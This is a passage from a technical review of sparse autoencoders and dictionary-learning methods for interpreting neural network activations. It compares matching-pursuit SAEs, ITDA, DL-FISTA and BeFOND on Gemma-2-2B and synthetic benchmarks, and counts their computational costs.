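An atom with an overlap of 0.9 can score at most 44% of the residual's length, while a perpendicular atom can score up to 100%. Matching pursuit can still select the overlapping atom if no other atom scores higher. In the three-atom example, it selects $a$ after $c$ despite their overlap of 0.8.

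The bound applies exactly only to the latest atom, because matching pursuit doesn't keep the residual perpendicular to earlier ones. But the team found that the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all the chosen atoms. This is expected when the atoms hardly overlap, since subtracting one then barely affects the scores of the others. When the residual is nearly perpendicular to them all, matching pursuit's coefficients are also close to the least-squares ones, so refitting them as OMP does would change little.

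Overlapping atoms are therefore much less of a problem for MP-SAE during training than for a one-step SAE, in which two similar atoms interfere whenever either should be active. MP-SAE can keep many similar atoms and use one at a time. These may represent sibling concepts, as the theory of conditional orthogonality predicts, or slightly different versions of one concept. The Babel function can't distinguish between the two. Strong overlap also weakens the guarantees that a greedy algorithm will find the right atoms, so low overlap among the chosen atoms doesn't show that the choices were correct.

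### Concepts shared between images and text

Models such as CLIP map images and captions into the same space, so that a photograph of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" receive similar vectors. Yet SAEs trained on these vectors tend to learn separate latents for images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests whether MP-SAE learns more shared latents from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. It trains the SAEs on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from the COCO dataset, with five active latents per input.

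For each latent $i$, the paper computes a modality score from its average activation on images and on text:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A score near 1 means the latent responds almost only to images, and a score near 0 means it responds almost only to text. For ordinary SAEs, most scores were close to one of these extremes. MP-SAE's scores were spread much more evenly, with many near 0.5. The team found the same overall pattern when they recalculated the scores using a different way of balancing the two kinds of input.

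The team's explanation is that images and captions differ in ways that have little to do with their content. MP-SAE can subtract these differences in its early steps, so that the residuals of an image and its caption become more alike. Later steps can then use the same atoms for both.

However, a score near 0.5 doesn't establish that a latent represents a shared concept. A latent that was equally active on photographs of zebras and captions about traffic would score 0.5, as would one that fitted noise in the late residuals of images and text alike. A more direct test would measure whether an image activates the same latents as its own caption more often than it does with an unrelated caption.

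## How do matching-pursuit SAEs perform on language models, and why can better reconstruction bring worse features?

On Gemma-2-2B, MP-SAEs reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents, but their latents are worse at identifying known concepts. Experiments on synthetic data show the same pattern, probably because matching pursuit can lower the error by using atoms whose features aren't in the input.

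### A comparison on Gemma-2-2B

David Chanin trained three MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each had about 32,000 atoms and was trained on 300 million tokens of text. Two used a residual threshold, which gave average L0s of about 85 and 265. The third took exactly 85 steps on every input. For comparison, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at both sparsity levels, with the same width and amount of text.

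The MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same L0, and the Matryoshka SAEs explained the least. The MP-SAE with a fixed number of steps did slightly better than the one with a threshold, so adapting the number of atoms to each input had no visible benefit.

The MP-SAEs did worst on the tests of their latents. Chanin used sparse probing on more than 140 classification tasks, with classifiers limited to either 1 or 16 latents. All the MP-SAEs scored notably lower than the other SAEs at both limits. They also did much worse on SAEBench's absorption test, where the Matryoshka SAEs did best.

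There was one clear advantage. None of the MP-SAEs had dead latents, even though Chanin used no auxiliary loss to revive them.

Chanin describes this as a few training runs and not a rigorous analysis. Chanin trained only one SAE for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and 300 million tokens is a short run for an SAE. Chanin also didn't examine what the latents represented. The absorption test might not suit a matching-pursuit encoder, though Chanin couldn't think of a reason why. Chanin advised people who want to interpret a language model to try other SAEs first.

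Chanin also noticed that the norms of the atoms in the sparser MP-SAEs fell below one during training. He left open whether this helps offset matching pursuit's tendency to overestimate the coefficients of the atoms it picks first, or lowers the training loss without producing better features.

### The same pattern with known features

To measure features directly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test much larger than those described so far. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Some features are much more common than others. A feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much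 in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The SAEs deliberately have only 4,096 atoms, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer atoms than the model has features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each setting. They computed the MCC of each SAE's dictionary. They also treated each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its atom and calculated the detector's F1 score.

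MP-SAEs again explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the inputs poorly but had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came between the two on both kinds of measure. MP-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs ranked broadly the same when the team changed how often features occurred, how strongly they were correlated and how deep the trees were.

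Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on this benchmark's 4,096 most common features, so a single linear score is nearly enough to detect them. This leaves matching pursuit less room to improve on a one-step encoder than it would have on data where no linear method can recover the features. But this doesn't explain why the MP-SAEs did worse than the one-step SAEs.

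### Fitting the input with accidental overlaps

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more superposition. A random direction's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.26 in 256.

As the overlaps grew, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while the MP-SAEs explained more even as their MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs overfit superposition noise, meaning they use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the input without learning the true features.

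A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose matching pursuit has already found and subtracted every active feature that has an atom. The residual then consists of features with no atom, and it points in a roughly random direction relative to the dictionary. One of the 4,096 atoms will still overlap with it by chance. Subtracting the best match removes slightly less than 1% of the residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256. Ten such steps would remove about 6% in 1,536 dimensions and roughly a third in 256.

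Each of these steps improves the reconstruction by activating a latent whose feature is absent. Matching pursuit does the same in the three-atom example, where it picks $c$ for an input made of $a$ and $b$ because $c$ overlaps with both.

A one-step encoder can't use accidental overlaps as easily. It scores every atom against the whole input, so a small positive score may come from a feature that another atom already reconstructs. Activating the latent would then increase the error, and training can adjust the encoder's offsets or thresholds to filter out such scores. MP-SAE has no threshold for individual scores. It scores atoms against the residual, where even an accidental match lowers the error, so the reconstruction loss doesn't discourage these matches.

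The accidental choices probably damage the dictionary as well. During training, an atom chosen by accident moves towards features other than its own, which would lower the MCC. Accidental choices could also explain why MP-SAEs have no dead latents, because an atom gets a gradient whenever matching pursuit selects it, and it can be the best match for some residual without representing a feature. If so, the absence of dead latents isn't good evidence that every atom has learned something useful.

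The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because the encoder and the dictionary change together. Running matching pursuit with the true directions as its dictionary would show how many wrong latents it still selects.

### Why matching pursuit can make absorption easier

Chanin suggests that absorption can also improve reconstruction without producing better features, because it frees a latent for use elsewhere. An encoder that reduces reconstruction error more effectively may also make more use of absorption.

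The earlier absorption example shows why matching pursuit might have an advantage. The atom $h$ for "short" combines $g$, the direction for "starts with S", with $s$, the direction for the rest of the word, so the general latent should stay inactive on "short".

This is awkward for a one-step encoder. If the detector for the general latent is $g$ itself, it scores 1 on "short" and also 1 on an S-word that has no atom of its own. No threshold can separate the two cases. The detector has to subtract $s$, along with the corresponding direction for every other word that has an absorbing atom. With 100 such words, each with its own perpendicular direction, the detector would be

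$$w = g - \sum_{j=1}^{100} s_j,$$

which is about ten times as long as $g$ and much more sensitive to anything else in the activation.

Matching pursuit avoids the problem because subtracting $h$ also removes $g$ from the residual. Absorption therefore does not reduce MP-SAE's accuracy, however many words are involved.

In the toy models, absorption disappeared when the encoder and decoder shared weights. MP-SAE also uses its atoms as detectors, but its subtraction step stops the general latent from firing alongside the absorbing atom, so nothing discourages absorption. Shared weights alone therefore probably don't explain MP-SAE's success on the small synthetic hierarchies.

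How much an SAE gains from merging concepts depends on the cost of an extra latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate this for a related kind of absorption, in which one shared direction replaces several active child concepts. Suppose that each latent costs $\lambda$, that $k$ children are active, and that the shared direction leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each child. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$, and the shared one costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The shared direction is cheaper when

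$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

This formula predicted the change from one kind of code to the other to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings tested. An MP-SAE has no explicit $\lambda$, but a fixed number of steps has a similar effect, because each step saved on one concept can reduce the error elsewhere.

### Why the hierarchy experiments gave a different answer

These results seem to contradict *From Flat to Hierarchical*, in which MP-SAE recovered a tree of 20 concepts exactly while other SAEs showed absorption. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

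One difference is the stopping rule. In the small tree, a parent and child that were active together had independent strengths, each with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A merged atom fits such a pair exactly only if the two strengths are equal, and otherwise leaves a residual with an average length of about 0.2. MP-SAE stopped once the residual was shorter than 0.05, so a merged atom would have been enough for only about one pair in six. For the rest, merging saved no latents and made the reconstruction worse.

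On Gemma, the MP-SAEs stopped after a fixed number of steps or at a residual length of 30 or 50, which left part of the activation unexplained by design. Under those conditions, an SAE can fit a parent and child slightly imperfectly and use its remaining atoms for larger errors. Chanin's results don't suggest that the choice between a fixed number of steps and a threshold matters much, since both kinds of MP-SAE did badly at probing. Whether the encoder has to reconstruct the input almost exactly may matter more.

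The data may matter even more. The small tree had as many dimensions as concepts and enough atoms for all of them, so once the right atoms were active, no error remained for other atoms to fit. In SynthSAEBench, some error always remains because most features have no atom. Hierarchy alone isn't enough for MP-SAE to learn good features in that setting. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees twice as deep, with two children per concept, MP-SAE still had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1.

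But SynthSAEBench doesn't include conditional orthogonality, the structure MP-SAE was designed for. The benchmark's feature directions are random, so siblings overlap no more than unrelated features do. If language models do have conditionally orthogonal concepts, MP-SAE should have had a chance to benefit from them on Gemma, but it did worse there too.

The choice of measure is a less convincing explanation, because both synthetic studies compare the learned atoms with known directions instead of testing interpretability indirectly. The evidence from vision models is more ambiguous. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that MP-SAE used increasingly varied combinations of latents as L0 rose, and that the atoms it used together overlapped little. Both results could reflect richer structure, but they would also occur if late atoms fit the residual by accident.

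The paper's claims are also narrower than the apparent conflict suggests. It presents MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and nonlinear structure, not as a better SAE in general, and warns that the method may be a poor match for flat or entangled representations. The only language model tested was a four-layer transformer trained on simple stories. Those tests measured reconstruction, overlap and the variety of latent combinations, but not whether latents matched known concepts.

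The most plausible explanation is therefore that MP-SAE recovers a hierarchy only when it has enough atoms for every concept and can keep running until the residual is almost zero. Repeating the tree experiment with fewer atoms than concepts, and then with a fixed number of steps, would test each condition separately.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The comparison on Gemma depends on benchmarks whose reliability is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the measures in SAEBench. The most reliable was sparse probing with a large collection of tasks, which is the version used in the MP-SAE comparison.

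The test itself adds little randomness. When Chanin repeated the one-latent test five times on the same Gemma SAE, the accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so a difference of more than 0.004 between two SAEs is unlikely to come from the test's random choices. Differences between training runs are a bigger problem. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and a different one scored highest on the 16-latent test each time. The test was much better at separating BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs, where the differences were several times larger than the fluctuations during training. An MP-SAE differs from a BatchTopK SAE at least as much as a Matryoshka SAE does, so a notable gap between an MP-SAE and a BatchTopK SAE is probably real, even with one training run each.

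Chanin also checked whether probing scores track feature quality, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, seven of them MP-SAEs. The table gives the rank correlation between the accuracy of probes for single features and the two measures based on the true features.

| Latents per probe | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |

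With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin's one-latent result on Gemma is therefore better evidence than the 16-latent one. Even the one-latent score is imperfect, especially for judging whether latents fire at the right times.

Sparse probing also does not use the decoder. Shuffling the atoms of a Gemma SAE, so that latents no longer matched their directions, left its score unchanged at 0.881. This is less of a concern for an MP-SAE because its atoms are also its detectors, so a low score means something is wrong with the atoms or with how matching pursuit chooses among them.

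Chanin couldn't run SAEBench's two intervention tests on the MP-SAEs because they took too long. The missing results may not matter much. Targeted probe perturbation was essentially uncorrelated with MCC at its standard setting, and on spurious correlation removal, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. These findings also weaken the earlier evidence from Pythia-160M that ISTA improves an SAE's codes, because that evidence relied partly on targeted probing.

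The audit omitted the absorption test because it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring overall quality. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains how the test works. Researchers first use sparse probes to find the main latents for each initial letter, then measure how much of the letter's direction is present in the activation. If the main latents contribute less than this amount, the test measures how much the other latents contribute. Absorption counts as complete if all the main latents are inactive and a single other latent contributes at least 40%.

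This procedure can penalise an encoder for avoiding double counting. In the earlier example of partial absorption, the activation for "short" is $g + s$, and the specific atom points along $s + 0.5g$. A one-step encoder that uses the atoms as detectors gives the general latent an activation of 1, which accounts for the whole letter direction, so the test registers no absorption. But the specific atom adds another 0.6 of the same direction, and the reconstruction error is 0.63.

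Matching pursuit picks the specific atom first and then gives the general latent an activation of 0.4. Together the two atoms supply exactly the right amount of $g$, and the error falls to 0.2. But the test attributes 60% of the letter direction to absorption, so this code scores worse than the one with the higher error, even though both use the same dictionary.

Trained one-step encoders have learned detectors, so they may double-count less than this, and it is unclear how much of the gap on Gemma comes from the effect. Running matching pursuit over the BatchTopK dictionaries and repeating the test would help to separate the encoder's contribution from the dictionary's. Either way, the general latent is harder to use as a detector if it is much weaker on some S-words than on others, because its weaker activations are harder to separate from noise. This may also partly explain the lower probing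 scores.

The evidence against MP-SAEs also comes largely from one researcher. Chanin ran the comparison on Gemma, co-wrote SynthSAEBench and carried out the benchmark audit. The Gemma and SynthSAEBench experiments use very different data, which makes their agreement more convincing, but an independent replication on another language model would strengthen the case considerably.

Iterative inference may not always lead to worse features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA to learn a dictionary for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers trained on its codes were more accurate than those trained on a TopK SAE's codes on all eight datasets, by 1.2 percentage points on average. These classifiers could use every latent, so unlike Chanin's one-latent probes, they don't test whether single latents match single concepts.

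## Do other ways of learning a dictionary with iterative inference work better?

The low probing scores of MP-SAEs could come from matching pursuit itself or from iterative inference in general. Four other methods learn a dictionary without an SAE's one-step encoder. On language models, LCA and ITDA did no better than good SAEs, and DL-FISTA did slightly better on a test where every method scores highly. BeFOND is the most promising, as it was clearly better at changing one attribute of the model's knowledge without disturbing others. Its success may come as much from the way it updates the dictionary as from its iterative inference.

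### Sparse coding on GPT-2 Small

O'Neill and colleagues learned their LCA dictionary for GPT-2 Small by optimising the codes for each batch of activations and then updating the atoms to reduce the remaining error. When they evaluated the latents with automated interpretability, the median F1 was near 0.6 for both this dictionary and an SAE. A dictionary trained with a multilayer encoder, which computes each code in a single pass rather than iteratively, reached 0.83.

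This is weak evidence against iterative inference because the LCA was poorly tuned, and its sparsity, which depended on a cut-off, was hard to match to the SAE's.

### ITDA: storing activations as atoms

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary without gradient descent. They start with some common activations and go through the training data, encoding each new activation with the atoms collected so far. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, they scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary. Atoms never change once added. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction.

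The encoder takes a fixed number of pursuit steps and allows negative coefficients. Leask and colleagues describe it as matching pursuit in the text, but their pseudocode uses OMP, which would give different coefficients whenever the chosen atoms are not orthogonal.

The comparison between ITDA and SAEs used the loss recovered on two Pythia models and on Gemma-2-2B, with the ITDA dictionaries cropped to a fixed size. On Pythia, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. ITDA was trained on 1.2 million tokens and the SAEs on hundreds of millions, but more data would probably not have helped ITDA, since it had already reached its best performance.

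A likely weakness is that a stored activation usually contains several features. Suppose $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are perpendicular features of length one, and the dictionary has stored $f_1 + f_2$, scaled to length one. When the input is $f_1 + f_3$, subtracting the best multiple of this atom leaves

$$(f_1 + f_3) - \tfrac12(f_1 + f_2) = \tfrac12 f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 + f_3.$$

The atom has removed half of $f_1$ and introduced an error along $f_2$, which was not in the input. Later atoms have to correct this, sometimes with negative coefficients.

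An example from Llama 3.1 70B shows how mixed the resulting codes can be. The input is the word "on" after "obtaining information" in a patent for a camera system. The largest coefficient in its code belongs to an atom from another patent, about electronic imaging. Other atoms come from patents on unrelated subjects, and one comes from a description of pregnancy that also contains "information on". The code seems to combine similarities of topic, genre and wording.

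Each atom's label is the text and token that produced it, but the label can mislead. One Llama atom came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. It responds most strongly to text about helping students, which the word alone wouldn't suggest. Leask and colleagues chose this atom and two other interpretable ones by hand, so the examples don't show how common such atoms are.

The ITDA paper's introduction describes ITDA's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs. Its discussion section is more cautious, reporting that ITDA often matches ReLU SAEs but does worse than recent designs such as TopK on both reconstruction and interpretability. The paper doesn't recommend ITDA as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

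ITDA is more useful for comparing models. Researchers can't directly compare two models' activations, but they can count how many text-and-token pairs appear in both models' dictionaries. Leask and colleagues used this overlap to match corresponding layers across five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium with 89% accuracy, compared with 78% for the best alternative they tested.

### DL-FISTA on language models

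DL-FISTA alternates between inferring codes with FISTA and updating the atoms. It limits each atom's length to one, because longer atoms would allow smaller codes and so reduce the L1 penalty without making the codes sparser. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned 2,048 atoms from 50,000 tokens on Pythia-70M, using 100 FISTA iterations during training and 200 during testing. They learned 16,384 atoms on Gemma-2-2B.

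They trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification datasets, and another on the raw activations. The table gives the mean test accuracy over three training runs.

| Classifier input | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes (TopK on Gemma) | 92.21% | 94.63% |

For every 1,000 passages on Gemma, DL-FISTA's codes gave about 12 more correct answers than the TopK SAE's, but only about two more than the raw activations. They beat the SAE's codes on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and the raw activations on six. On Pythia, their lead over the raw activations was about as large as the standard deviation of the raw-activation score.

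Because the classifiers could use every latent, high accuracy mainly shows that a code preserves the information in the activation. Raw activations score almost as well as DL-FISTA even though their individual entries are hard to interpret. Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't report L0 for either method, so DL-FISTA may have kept more information simply by using more latents.

The test also leaves out new combinations of features, where DL-FISTA should help most and where its advantage on synthetic data was clearest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they could not test this on a language model.

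### BeFOND: inference over on/off latents

BeFOND, by Vafaii and colleagues, treats each latent as either on or off. An active latent contributes its whole atom to the reconstruction, so the atom's length represents the feature's typical strength. The encoder estimates the probability $p_i$ that each latent is on, starting from a learned base rate that is low for most latents. It then repeatedly updates the log-odds $u_i$. With the noise variance set to one, each step is

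$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\Big(d_i^\top x - \sum_{j \ne i}(d_i^\top d_j)\,p_j - \tfrac12\|d_i\|^2\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_i}}.$$

The expression in brackets is how much half the squared error would fall if latent $i$ switched on, with the other latents contributing according to their current probabilities. As in ISTA, active atoms reduce the evidence for atoms that overlap with them.

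In a small example, two atoms have length 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the input is exactly the first atom. Each latent starts with a 1% probability of being on, and $\eta = 1$. After one step, the first latent's probability is 96%, and the second's has risen to 4% because its atom partly matches the input. After the next step, the first latent is almost certain to be on, and the second's probability has fallen to about 0.002%.

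The probabilities are not exact, because the encoder uses the base rate only once, at the start, but counts the evidence from the same input again at every step. More steps can therefore push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 without any new information. At the end, BeFOND keeps latents with a probability above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero, so L0 can't be set directly.

### Learning rare features faster

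An ordinary gradient step changes an atom only in response to inputs on which its latent fires. An atom that fires on one input in 10,000 therefore learns about 1,000 times more slowly than one that fires on one in ten. BeFOND divides out this difference. For a latent that never fires with any other, the update is

$$\Delta d_i \propto \frac{1}{\bar p_i}\;\mathbb{E}\big[p_i\,(x - d_i)\big],$$

where $\bar p_i$ is how often the latent is expected to fire. If that expectation is correct, the atom moves towards the average of the inputs on which it fires, at a rate that doesn't depend on its frequency. The full rule also corrects for latents that fire together, by using the inverse of a matrix of joint firing probabilities. Statisticians call this kind of rescaled update a natural gradient.

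Vafaii and colleagues prove that every atom's error shrinks at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and the expected firing statistics match the actual ones. Both conditions hold only approximately in training. The paper also analyses Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs. In their simplified setting, Adam's rescaling of its steps only partly corrects the imbalance in learning speed between frequent and rare atoms. A 1,000-fold difference in firing frequency would still leave at least a 32-fold difference in learning speed.

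Unlike MP-SAE, BeFOND doesn't send gradients back through the inference steps. It computes the codes, treats them as fixed and then updates the atoms.

### BeFOND's results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND with up to 524,288 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used 50 million tokens and first whitened the activations, which makes their variance equal in every direction. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and a mean-field baseline on the same whitened activations and the same number of tokens. Like BeFOND, the mean-field baseline infers on/off latents iteratively, but it learns its dictionary with Adam.

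The evaluation used sparse probing on 113 classification tasks and a test called RAVEL. In RAVEL, researchers try to change one attribute that the model associates with something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended change succeeds and how often the other attributes stay the same.

The table gives one-latent probing accuracy, then the RAVEL score. The last column gives the scores of the best released Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU SAEs trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens.

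| Atoms | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field with Adam | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.771 / 0.786 | 0.767 / 0.729 | 0.768 / 0.731 | 0.761 / 0.696 | 0.773 / 0.749 |
| 65,536 | 0.776 / 0.814 | 0.770 / 0.745 | 0.772 / 0.737 | 0.757 / 0.733 | 0.779 / 0.749 |
| 131,072 | 0.785 / 0.816 | 0.773 / 0.751 | 0.773 / 0.739 | 0.754 / 0.734 | 0.781 / 0.749 |
| 524,288 | 0.789 / 0.827 | 0.773 / 0.748 | 0.774 / 0.743 | 0.751 / 0.685 | 0.774 / 0.756 |

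The strongest results are on RAVEL, where BeFOND led at every width. At the largest width, it beat BatchTopK both at making the intended change (0.800 against 0.719) and at preserving other attributes (0.854 against 0.776). Stronger interventions alone are unlikely to explain both gains, because they would tend to disturb the other attributes more.

BeFOND's advantage in probing is much smaller and is clear only in the larger dictionaries. At 16,384 atoms, the difference between BeFOND and the other SAEs trained on 50 million tokens is within the variation between training runs, and Gemma Scope is slightly ahead. With five latents per classifier, the methods are nearly equal at every dictionary size.

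BeFOND also has a lower area under the ROC curve (AUC) than BatchTopK at the three smaller widths, meaning that its activations are less reliably higher for positive examples than for negative ones. Latents that are nearly binary give many examples almost the same activation, which makes the examples harder to rank.

BeFOND kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs mostly levelled off. A rule that learns rare features faster would produce this pattern, since extra atoms tend to represent rarer concepts. But a shortage of training data probably doesn't fully explain why ordinary SAEs levelled off, because Gemma Scope's probing score also fell between 131,072 and 524,288 atoms, despite 8 billion training tokens.

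Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND matched the largest of these Gemma Scope SAEs at one-latent probing after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's training data. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because a high score on this test doesn't require billions of tokens. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also roughly matched Gemma Scope at this width with 50 million tokens.

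The comparison doesn't match L0 either. Each ordinary SAE used the better of two L0 targets, between 200 and 800 active latents, while BeFOND's settings determined its L0. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the RAVEL result at the largest width, because BatchTopK scored nearly the same at both of its targets (0.747 and 0.748).

### Separating inference from learning

On Gemma, BeFOND's probing accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps, while its RAVEL scores generally improved for longer. The first step resembles an ordinary encoder, because every input starts from the same probabilities, so the interference term is constant. The later steps add explaining away, which seems to help interventions more than probing. However, these tests all used a dictionary that BeFOND had learned with iterative inference, so they don't show how good a dictionary it would have learned without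 iteration.

The ablations that change training use synthetic data from SynthSAEBench. In one, Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions that let active atoms suppress overlapping ones during inference. With 4,096 atoms in 256 dimensions, this lowered the dictionary's MCC from 0.69 to 0.28. The drop was smaller in higher dimensions, where atoms overlap less. Better inference therefore gives the dictionary better codes to learn from, as well as improving the final codes.

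Another ablation kept BeFOND's natural-gradient inference but replaced its dictionary update with a plain gradient step. The full method reached a higher MCC after 1,000 updates (0.50) than the ablated version did after 100,000. Plain gradient descent is a weak baseline, though, so a comparison with Adam gives a more realistic idea of the benefit. In the same setting, BeFOND reached 0.90 and the mean-field method with Adam reached 0.78, although these two methods also differ in their inference and tuning.

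### Why BeFOND does better than MP-SAE

No published experiment compares BeFOND with MP-SAE on a language model. Vafaii and colleagues compared them on SynthSAEBench, including a setting with 16,384 atoms and 16,384 features. The table shows the dictionary's MCC, the F1 score over all features and over the rarest quarter of them, and the number of dead latents.

| Method | MCC | F1 | F1, rare features | Dead latents |
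|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
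| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |

MP-SAE did much better here than in the earlier tests, which had only 4,096 atoms. This supports the idea that MP-SAE needs an atom for every feature, because otherwise it fits the leftover error with atoms that match by chance.

On/off latents make such accidental matches harder to use. Suppose the unexplained part of the input has a component of 0.4 along an atom of length 4. Matching pursuit, with the atom scaled to length one, could activate it with coefficient 0.4 and lower the squared error by 0.16. BeFOND can only add the whole atom, which would overshoot. The bracket in its update equals $4 \times 0.4 - 8 = -6.4$, so the latent stays off.

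But the on/off form can't be enough, because the mean-field baseline has it too and scored below the ordinary SAEs on Gemma. This suggests that BeFOND's learning rule also matters, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Mean-field training was unstable at the largest width, where its RAVEL scores varied far more between runs than any other method's, so poor optimisation may explain some of its low scores.

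Tuning could also explain part of BeFOND's lead over ordinary SAEs. In the table, JumpReLU's MCC rose from 0.483 to 0.861 with changes to the sparsity targets and learning rates and measures to revive dead latents. BeFOND still came first, but by a much smaller margin. On Gemma, Vafaii and colleagues adjusted several BeFOND settings to the dictionary's width, but for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs they kept one constant learning rate and selected only the L0. Better tuning of those SAEs might narrow the gap there as well.

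The Gemma evaluations may also exaggerate the difference between BeFOND and MP-SAE. Chanin's MP-SAEs, with about 32,000 atoms, scored notably below BatchTopK at probing. At the two nearest widths, 16,384 and 65,536 atoms, BeFOND's probing lead over BatchTopK was under one percentage point. BeFOND had larger advantages on RAVEL and in much wider dictionaries, but Chanin's comparison covered neither.

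Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by training an ordinary SAE with BeFOND's dictionary update, and by training BeFOND with an ordinary update and equally careful tuning. Vafaii and colleagues cite Dario Picozzi (2026), who applies a related rescaling to TopK SAEs while keeping their encoders, so the learning rule doesn't require iterative inference.

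## What does iterative encoding cost in computation?

An SAE encoder multiplies each activation by one matrix. An iterative solver repeats a multiplication of that size at every step, so choosing 85 latents one at a time takes roughly 85 times as much arithmetic. Measured slowdowns range from under 3 times for a solver that picks all its latents at once to over 10,000 times for OMP with poorly matched software. The slowdown is usually smaller in training.

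### Counting operations

This example uses an activation with $n = 2{,}304$ entries, a dictionary of $m = 32{,}768$ atoms and a code with $k = 85$ latents, which is about the size of the sparser MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation. The encoder needs $mn$, or about 75 million, operations. Adding up the 85 chosen atoms takes only $kn$, or about 0.2 million, so the table omits this step.

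| Method | Operations per activation | Relative to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 75 million | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, 85 steps | 6.4 billion | 85 |
| OMP, 85 steps | 6.4 billion | 85.2 |
| Gradient pursuit, using only the chosen atoms for the step size | 6.4 billion | 85.1 |
| Gradient pursuit, using the whole dictionary for the step size | 12.8 billion | 170 |
| FISTA, 100 iterations | 15.1 billion | 200 |

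Matching pursuit scores every atom at each step, and this scoring makes up nearly all of its computation. Gradient pursuit also multiplies the dictionary by its search direction. That direction has at most 85 non-zero entries, so this adds very little computation if the software skips the zeros. Google DeepMind's implementation includes the zeros, which doubles the number of operations. FISTA multiplies by the dictionary twice per iteration, once to reconstruct the activation and once to score the atoms.

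OMP's least-squares refits add little computation. Extending a QR factorisation by one atom at a time takes about 17 million operations over the whole run, less than a quarter of one encoder pass. Starting each refit from scratch takes about 480 million, or 7% of the total.

The refits matter more when scoring takes little computation, as it does for Expander SAEs, whose atoms have only a few non-zero entries. Mendoza-Smith timed OMP on an ordinary processor with 7 non-zero entries per atom. Storing only those entries made OMP 11 times faster, and extending the factorisation instead of restarting it made it another six times faster. With a dense dictionary, the two changes together only raised the speed from 3.1 to 5.5 tokens per second.

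### Storing the inner products between atoms

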